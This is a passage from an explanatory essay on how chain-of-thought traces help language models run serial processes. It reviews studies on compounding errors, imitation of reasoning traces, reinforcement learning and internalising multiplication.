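*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of short questions, but it makes the model reliable on tasks ten times as long.

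Real errors need not be independent, and the results of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues can serve as a check. One version of their model kept only the current state of the program and updated it line by line. It got 96.3% of individual states right, and a run took 8.3 lines on average. The formula predicts that 73% of whole runs would succeed, and the measured figure was 73.3%. A second version worked through smaller instructions, with 98.8% of states right and 38.8 instructions per run. There the formula predicts about 63%, but the model achieved 73.5%. Its errors were probably concentrated in a few difficult functions, which leaves more runs without any error. (Using average lengths makes both predictions approximate.)

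The formula can also overestimate accuracy. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) taught a small Llama model to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They first trained it on the separate operations, such as extracting a digit or adding the carry, until it got at least 99% of each kind right. A five-digit problem involves roughly 25 such operations, so the formula predicts that the model should solve at least 78% of problems. It solved 42.1%, compared with 13.5% for a model trained on complete traces without the separate practice. An operation may be harder in the middle of a long trace than on its own. The model also often stopped before finishing, and the researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to continue.

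Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up when a model has already been told what to do. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing intermediate steps. All but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, the chance of getting all 15 turns right would be 86%, but the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

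Accuracy dropped partly because the text was getting longer, but Sinha and colleagues found another cause by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. With more wrong answers in the record, the model was more likely to get turn 100 wrong, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Very large models had little trouble with a long record of correct answers, but errors in the record still affected them.

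Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One reason may be that this training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text. Removing the earlier turns also weakened the effect in ordinary models.

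Another test measured how many words models could be given at once and still add up their values with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, couldn't handle more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 words. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones can probably go further. A shallow circuit can add a long list of numbers, so the failures without written steps don't reveal a limit of the architecture.

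### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., Apple, 2025) argued that reasoning models only appear to think, because they fail once a puzzle gets long enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard method is to move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, then move the others on top of it. This takes $2^n - 1$ moves for *n* discs. The models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt included the algorithm. In this case, a correct description and room to write out the steps were not enough.

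Critics replied that the test itself caused part of the collapse. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the answer would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the models to write in one reply. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of characters cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, so any answer counted as a failure. Neither objection explains why models failed on solvable puzzles when they had room to write more, and the Apple researchers reported that models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles even though they had tokens left.

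Sinha and colleagues think those models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then made a mistake executing it. Small errors compound, which can make such a failure look sudden. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, whatever the size of the tower. It would solve 8 discs 77% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs only 2% of the time. The success rate falls this far because four more discs make the solution 16 times as long, even if the way the model works stays the same.

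The Apple results are therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't reason, but better evidence that they didn't run the algorithm reliably. A person with pencil and paper would also make mistakes over a thousand moves, but could check the position and go back. Failures in execution still count against a model's ability to run a described process, even if the model understood the instructions perfectly.

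### Which benchmarks gain from a chain

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether the theory of serial depth predicts where written reasoning helps. Three models with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights answered questions from five common benchmarks, once with a short limit on the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three models.

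| Benchmark | Content | Assigned class | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | P-complete | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | P-complete | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | L | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | TC0 | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | TC0 | 0 to +3 |

P-complete problems are as hard as any with a polynomial-time algorithm, and L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n*. The gains roughly follow these classes, but assigning the benchmarks to them is doubtful. The classes describe problems whose size can grow without limit, while a GSM8K question needs only two to eight steps of arithmetic. Addition, multiplication and division each have shallow circuits, and stacking eight of these gives another shallow circuit. Strictly,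 problems with at most eight such steps are therefore in TC0, the same class as the benchmarks that gained almost nothing.

Kurtulush describes the classification as heuristic and checked it by having another language model label individual questions. For ARC, the model's labels matched the assigned problem type only 1.5% of the time. Kurtulush argues that the relabelling doesn't affect the depth classes, since both types for ARC are in TC0. This defence doesn't work for HumanEval, which is in class L in the classification but is given the depth of a P-complete task in the test of whether gains rise with depth.

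Comparing questions with different numbers of steps within one benchmark is more informative. Without reasoning, the largest model got 54% of one-step GSM8K questions right. Its accuracy fell to 18% on questions with four to six steps and 7% on those with seven or more, although there were only 14 questions in that last group. With reasoning, its accuracy stayed above 91% for every number of steps. Changing the names and numbers in the questions left the gain from reasoning at 60 to 65 percentage points, so memorised answers don't explain the gain.

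The results for MMLU and ARC are harder to interpret. Kurtulush expected reasoning to make the models worse there, but it didn't. The models already got 69% to 95% right without it, perhaps because they had seen some of the questions in training, so there was less room for improvement. Longer reasoning also gives a model more computation of every kind, and the experiment can't separate that from extra serial steps. Kurtulush also mentions an unconditional proof by Chen and colleagues that transformers of fixed depth fail at certain serial tasks. For these three models, the proof would apply only to prompts longer than about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

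### Does the process belong to the model?

When a model tracks the cups in writing, no single pass runs the whole process. One can conclude that the model runs it with the help of its own text, or that only the model and the text together do. (Whether the written steps are really the ones that lead to the answer is a separate question.)

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar question about people in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They mentioned people who do long multiplication with pen and paper, and they imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and should therefore count as part of his mind. For this to hold, the notebook must be reliably at hand and easy to consult, and Otto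 must normally trust what he finds in it.

A chain of thought meets these conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook does. The model writes the chain itself and can draw on all of it in every pass. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found suggests that ordinary models even rely too heavily on what they have written. The loop is more necessary than a notebook, because without it a language model can produce only one token.

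Critics of the extended mind object that depending on a tool doesn't make it part of the thinker, just as a calculator doesn't become part of the accountant who uses it. By the same argument, the written orders are just input to a network that can apply one move. This view fits the fact that the weights stay the same while the text grows, and it fits cases where an outside program carries out more of the process. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had some models replace the old state with the new one at each step instead of keeping the whole history, and Ben Slama and Armetta used a program to check whether the model had finished. Hardly anyone would say that a model ran the code it wrote if a Python interpreter executed it.

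The answer depends on what counts as part of the model, though the theorems hold either way. For the cup game, it seems reasonable to include the ordinary loop, because the network chooses every token and nothing else computes the new orders. Then a transformer can run a process that doesn't fit into one pass. But its weights need to contain only the rule for a single move and a way to find the next one, so the same model may be unable to follow the game when it has to answer immediately.

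## Does imitating written reasoning teach reasoning or only its form?

A written trace of reasoning gives a network practice at each step of a process, but only if the writer included the steps. Most people publish the result and a few of the steps that led to it. A mathematician may try a dozen functions before finding one that makes a proof work, but the published proof begins "Consider the function" and gives only the last one. The failed attempts are missing from the text a model trains on. To predict the function, the model would have to do the missing search itself, within one forward pass, or find some substitute for it.

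### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He was responding to the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. But the list puts 8,051 first, so a model has to factor it to predict the next number, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, a person may take an hour to write a rap battle, while training rewards a model for predicting each word immediately.

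The argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about what training rewards, and it doesn't settle what a given network can learn. One reply objected that there is no reason to expect current architectures to predict that well with any realistic size and amount of data. Another pointed out that a transformer applies only a few dozen simple operations in a row to each vector.

The five cups give this objection a number. Suppose a web page lists 1,000 random moves and then the final order, which the writer found by moving real cups. A network that can work out the order has a loss of zero on that line. One that can only guess among the 60 reachable orders has a loss of

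$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 5.9 \text{ bits}$$

Training favors any change to the weights that reduces this loss. But if the conjecture about shallow circuits is right, a network with a fixed number of layers can barely do better than guessing once the game is long enough, no matter how many such pages it trains on. Yudkowsky is right that the task can require more intelligence than the writer has, but training on it doesn't add layers to the network.

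Jacob Andreas, who also worked on the experiments with five reshuffled objects, gave a related account in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a model predicting text can infer something about the writer's state, such as beliefs and desires, because that state affects what comes next. Suppose a pupil writes 27 + 35 = 52 and then begins 48 + 26. A good predictor would infer that the pupil forgets to carry, and predict 64.

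Limited depth is less of an obstacle here, because several wrong sums point to the same habit and a network can compare them in parallel. It matters much more when the writer's state is the result of a long computation, such as the order of cups the writer has tracked through 1,000 moves. Different thoughts can also lead to the same words. Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model could recover enough of a writer's thinking from something as imprecise as text.

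A shallow network can detect that a writer is an expert who has thought hard about a problem, and write just as confidently, without being able to work out the expert's conclusions itself.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Some developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. They were trained on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT output, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each reply rated about 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

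On tests with known answers, however, training on the conversations didn't improve LLaMA's scores. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 31, while LLaMA with 13 billion weights scored 20 before the training and 15 after it. Its scores on coding and exam questions didn't improve either. ChatGPT's style did transfer almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two ChatGPT replies to the same question. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

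The same LLaMA model did better with narrower imitation, scoring 27 after training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small amount of further training mainly draws out knowledge already in the model, and that developers would gain more from better base models.

This is good evidence about copying answers but weaker about copying reasoning. Natural Questions tests knowledge of facts, which reasoning can't supply. ChatGPT's replies in 2023 were also mostly finished explanations, like those in a textbook, with few of the checks and failed attempts found in long reasoning traces.

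### Structure and content in long traces

Two years later, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 were producing traces thousands of tokens long, with frequent revisions of earlier steps. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 such traces. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, and by a similar amount when they adjusted fewer than 5% of the weights.

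To find out what the model was learning, they took 4,618 correct mathematical traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them before training the model on them. Some changes affected the content of individual steps, for example by replacing digits with random ones. Others affected the structure, by deleting steps, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from other problems. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

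| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

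Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. The models trained on damaged structure support the claim about structure, because they learned the form of careful reasoning but not how to use it. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the model's replies began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". With two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used such phrases 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but got fewer problems right.

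The second half of the claim is less certain, because the tolerance for wrong digits may partly come from averaging over many examples. When 70% of digits are random, a given digit is still correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the nine wrong digits has a probability of only 0.07. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly and always wrote the most probable digit would make no extra mistakes. When all the digits are random, every digit has a probability of 0.1, so the traces contain no information about arithmetic, and accuracy collapses. The model could also do arithmetic before it was trained on the traces, so it didn't need to learn it from them.

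The traces seem to have taught the model when to check a result and when to start again. Li and colleagues found another sign of this when they let the original model try each problem many times and counted its best attempt. On a set of olympiad problems, one attempt after training was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely solved these problems even with several attempts, gained very little from the same traces.

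Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short worked solutions from a public collection lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training it on the long traces raised its accuracy to 89.2%. On the AIME, the model trained on short solutions wrote 687 tokens per problem and the one trained on long traces wrote 15,902. The extra tokens give the network many more serial steps, so the advantage of long traces can't come entirely from showing how to recover from mistakes. But the result fits the idea that polished solutions leave out much of what a network needs.

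### Four habits in a number game

In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues used the game in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) to study why some models improve much more than others under reinforcement learning. They trained two 3-billion-weight models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, in the same way for 250 steps, rewarding correct solutions. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

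They traced the difference to four habits in the models' writing: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four before training, while Llama rarely did. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights showed them more often than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked.

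To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. With the same rewards as before, Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all of these traces ended in wrong answers. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so length alone didn't explain the benefit. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of the four habits. Ordinary web text therefore contains useful examples of checking and revising, but Llama had not learned enough from them in its original training.

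A failed attempt at Countdown can still be a good example of searching. The remark "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is true and useful even if the writer never reaches the target. Training on wrong answers therefore corrupts the data much less than pairing traces with the wrong problems would. A language model also counted habits such as verification from the wording of the traces, so the counts alone don't show that a sentence beginning "Let's verify" checks anything. The improvement after training with rewards is better evidence that the model learned more than the wording.

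### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used traces that a program can check line by line. Their task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next, which is the cell with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

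Here *g(n)* is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h(n)* is the distance from *n* to the goal if there were no walls. For a cell three steps from the start and at least seven from the goal, *f* is 3 + 7 = 10. Each line of the trace gives a cell, its *g* and *h* values, and whether the algorithm is adding the cell to its list of options or has finished with it.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with another maze's trace. A third group trained on the mazes and paths without traces. They repeated the comparison on the pretrained model Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 mazes and traces in plain English. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

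| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, mazes without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| From scratch, mazes without loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| From scratch, mazes without loops | Caves with loops | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% | – |
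| From scratch, randomly placed walls | Caves with loops | 62.1% | 95.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Same kind | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Long corridors | 99.3% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes without loops | Caves with loops | 53.4% | 38.1% | 61.5% |

The models trained from scratch on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting weights gave similar results. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help for reasons unrelated to what they appear to mean to a reader.

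The researchers regard the results for Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with this, but these results are less favorable to their conclusion. With swapped traces, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse than with no traces on two of the three kinds of maze reported, and much worse on the third. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points over paths alone. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B had already trained on mazes and only had to learn the answer format.

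### Arithmetic with the wrong solution attached

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on invented school word problems. Two of the researchers, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, also worked on the maze study. In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and so on, and the task is to find the number of organs in a marsh. The arithmetic works like a clock with 23 hours, so 21 + 18 is 16. Every quantity depends on others in a known way, so a program can check whether each line of a solution uses the right quantities.

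The researchers trained 12-layer transformers with 124 million weights on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems needing up to 23. Besides swapping solutions between problems, they tried scrambling all the tokens in the first part of each solution and leaving the rest intact.

| Training traces | 1–15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
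| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. On longer problems, models trained on swapped traces scored barely above that, while models trained on correct traces did much better. The swapped traces also don't explain those models' 82% accuracy on the easier mix of problems, since a model without traces reached 88%.

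Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no measurable harm, although none of these models' traces passed the check. Two identical training runs with correct traces differed by about ten points at 23 operations, so the small differences in the table mean little. Depth may explain the lack of harm. The model without traces correctly answered every problem of up to four operations and 94% of those with seven. If the opening lines are unreadable, a network can probably compute the few quantities they should contain in one pass and continue from there. Losing half the lines leaves too much to compute at once.

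Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Its traces were invalid for 20 of 4,047 correct answers (0.5%) at 15 operations and for 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) at 23 operations. More than half of those 750 traces looked valid unless compared with the problem.

Many of these answers were lucky, so this result doesn't show that the model solved a third of those problems by some hidden route. In 377 of the 750 traces, the decisive fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the result, usually because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, which is common with only 23 possible values. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The checking program couldn't parse 352 other traces, so they provide little evidence of how the model got its answer.

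Models trained on these problems usually compute only the quantities needed to answer the question, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But the training solutions also include only those quantities, and every training question asks about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity instead, 3.7% of the correct solutions to problems generated with 20 operations contained unnecessary steps, up from 0.4%. In a version with more irrelevant information, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The model still left out unnecessary steps most of the time, so it had partly learned to select the relevant ones, but part of its apparent planning was a habit copied from the training data.

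### Why the two studies disagree

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of test differ in what they require. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, while the harder word problems needed more operations in sequence. A useless trace hurts performance most when the computation no longer fits into a single forward pass.

The length of the answers may also matter. The answer to a word problem is one number, so a model with a useless trace must produce it in one pass. For a maze, the answer is a path, which the model writes one step at a time, reading the earlier steps before choosing the next. It can therefore compute in sequence while writing the answer, even if the trace before it belongs to another maze.

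That still doesn't explain why swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% for the models trained from scratch. The models may have learned facts from these traces that hold in every maze, such as which cells are next to each other and how far apart two cells are. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped traces contain some general information of this kind. Qwen3-8B had probably learned such facts already, which would explain why swapped traces didn't help it. Alternatively, the extra tokens may let a network do more parallel computation. Neither study tests these explanations.

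Training on correct A* traces may also hurt performance, because the traces run to thousands of tokens and any mistake can mislead a model that relies on them. With randomly placed walls, 31% of the traces from the model trained on correct ones contained a formatting error that stopped the checking program from reading further, compared with 4% from the model trained on swapped ones. Some models reached the length limit without giving a path. A model trained on swapped traces gains nothing from relying on its own trace, so such errors should do less harm to its answers.

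The studies agree on one point. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested a model trained on correct traces on mazes that needed a longer search than those in training. The share of correct paths with an invalid trace rose from 12% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 48% on the hardest ones. They report no such test for swapped traces, though that test would have been the closest equivalent to the one with harder word problems.

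The results suggest that a valid trace is most useful when the answer depends on a long chain of steps that the network can't carry out elsewhere. They don't support the claim that a trace's meaning is irrelevant. The scrambled solutions show that a trace can help even if part of it is wrong, but the parts that later steps depend on have to contain the right intermediate results.

### Learning from traces and learning from rewards

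A network that imitates a trace *z* for a question *x* lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{imit}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token *t*. Every token counts, whether or not it helps to find the answer. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own trace and instead raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x, z)\,\big]$$

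where the reward *r* is, for example, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

People write out their reasoning for other people, so they may skip steps that a network can't compute in one pass and spell out sums that it could do without help. A model trained to imitate their writing learns to skip and spell out the same things. Rewarding correct answers instead reinforces whatever traces lead this particular network to them, even if a human reader would find the steps too small, too large or meaningless.

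DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of this kind of training. According to Puduppully and colleagues, DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format, regardless of what its traces contained. Its developers drew attention to an "aha" moment, when the model seemed to notice a better approach partway through a solution. But the model had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so it could have learned to write such moments from human examples. The rewards would then have made them more frequent because they helped the model reach correct answers.

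Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed habits a model had acquired by imitation. After Llama was trained on traces with all four habits, reinforcement learning made it check and backtrack more often, but set fewer subgoals and work backwards less. The unmodified Qwen model at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, and had evidently learned to do without such remarks.

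The maze models changed in a similar way when Valmeekam and colleagues trained them further with rewards for valid paths. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on the same kind of maze rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid A* trace fell from 81% to 43%. The model trained on swapped traces improved from 89% to 98.5% and still never produced a valid trace. For mazes without loops, however, the share of valid traces rose by about a point.

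Reinforcement learning has its own limitation, which is that it can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. The maze study used a method called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. Attempt *i* gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In groups of 16, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has at least one success in 15% of groups. At a success rate of 0.01%, the figure is 0.16%.

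This fits the finding that Llama needed examples of backtracking before rewards could help it much. Imitation can make a useful habit common enough for rewards to reinforce, and rewards can then adapt it to the network. But none of these experiments directly measures the size of the steps. A better test would train two copies of the same network, one on human solutions and one with rewards, then compare how much computation each written step requires.

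### What a trace adds to a description

A description of Countdown might include the rule "if a result is too high, go back and try another combination." As with the rule for the cups, a network can learn to predict this sentence without applying it. Training on a trace makes the network predict the next attempt from the failed one, so over thousands of traces it has to predict whether to continue or go back in thousands of situations.

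A trace doesn't normally state the rule, however, so the network has to infer it from examples and may infer the wrong one. Li and colleagues' models that wrote "Wait" at the start of a solution had learned that such words are common, but not that they should follow a mistake. The word-problem models had learned to work towards the last quantity in the chain, which was correct for every training question but not for every possible one. A one-sentence description could rule out either error.

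The two kinds of text can therefore complement each other, as long as the network can apply the description to the case at hand. But if the writer took a step without writing it down, and the network cannot do that step in one pass, neither kind of text supplies it. Someone has to write the step down, or the network has to find a sequence of smaller steps that works, which it can do under reinforcement learning if it occasionally succeeds.

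## Can a process learned in writing be moved inside the network?

Someone who learns long multiplication starts by writing down every partial product, and with practice may do small sums without paper. A language model might learn in the same way, by training on written steps and later answering without them, which is called internalisation. If it works, the network can run the process, or a substitute for it, in far fewer passes. The theorems that limit what a single pass can compute hold for every setting of the weights, so internalisation can't raise that limit. But many networks probably don't use all their depth.

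### Deleting the trace a few tokens at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that had learned to write the full trace, then kept training it as they deleted the trace from the front. For 12 × 34, the trace contains the partial products 48 and 360. All numbers are written units first, which makes their digits easier to predict.

| Stage | Question | Remaining trace | Answer |
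|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | None | 8 0 4 |

At training step *t*, the loss is

$$L_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(y,\ z_{s(t)+1}, \ldots, z_m \mid x\big)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ the trace, and *s(t)* the number of tokens deleted so far. Once *s(t)* reaches *m*, the network trains on questions and answers alone.

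In the multiplication experiments, Deng and colleagues deleted eight more tokens of the trace after each pass through the training data. Each deletion abruptly changes what the network has to predict, which makes training unstable. Deleting 16 tokens at a time failed on seven-digit numbers. Even with eight, just one of two nine-digit runs, identical except for their random seed, learned the task. Deleting the trace from the end also worked much worse than deleting it from the start. The researchers suspect this is because the network can spread the work of the early tokens over all the positions of the question, whereas the last tokens depend on the earlier ones and have to be computed in only a few positions.

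GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, was the only model trained to internalise multiplication. The other models in the table are for comparison, and GPT-4 received only five examples in its prompt rather than special training.

| Model | Weights | Method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | Writes the trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
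| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | Internalised | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | Trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| MathGLM | 100 million | Trained on answers only | 80% | 56% | – | – |
| MathGLM | 2 billion | Trained on answers only | 95% | 90% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Not given | Writes steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Not given | Answers at once | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

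For nine-digit numbers, the internalised model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out the trace. The trace has 246 tokens, so a 12-layer network can't be working through it one token per layer. The model still writes the product one digit at a time, which takes about 18 passes, but the work for each digit has to fit into 12 layers.

With 11-digit numbers, the model could not multiply reliably once the whole trace was removed, but with only part of it removed, it got more than 70% right at four times the speed. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. Training may also be a cause, since they stopped every run after 24 hours at most, and shallow circuits can multiply numbers of any length.

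Internalisation worked less well on the school word problems in GSM8K. Mistral 7B got 38% right after training on answers alone, 51% after internalisation and 68% when it wrote out its steps. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so internalisation added only three percentage points. The steps in word problems may be harder to absorb because, unlike multiplications, which all follow the same pattern, the problems differ in which quantities have to be combined.

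### Weights that exist but that training misses

A smaller version of this experiment shows especially clearly that a network can fail to learn a function it is able to express. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to multiply four-digit numbers. With internalisation, the network got every test problem right. When the same network trained on answers alone, it got about 1% right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. The architecture can't explain this failure, because the success with internalisation proves that suitable weights exist.

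To see what is difficult, number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units of the two factors. Digit *k* of the product comes from

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

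When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the product depends on one pair of digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on four pairs and, through the carry, on six more. The network trained on answers first learned the two digits on the right and the one on the far left, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum, a setting of the weights from which small changes no longer improve the predictions. A likely reason is that knowing all but one of the products in a column barely helps predict the last digit of their sum, so the network's predictions hardly improve when it finds only some of the products.

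In the first layer of the successful network, each attention head combines two digits, one from each factor, and the network stores their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the products that belong to that column and those that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues also trained a linear readout to recover $\hat c_k$ from the second layer, and it was far more accurate for this network than for the failed one.

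This differs slightly from the process in the traces. A trace multiplies the whole first factor by one digit of the second, writes down this partial product and adds it to a running total. The network works column by column and never seems to form the partial products. Internalisation taught it to multiply, but by a different procedure that fits into two layers.

The researchers then repaired ordinary training without using traces. They required two attention heads in the second layer to predict the column sums, and added the error to the usual loss:

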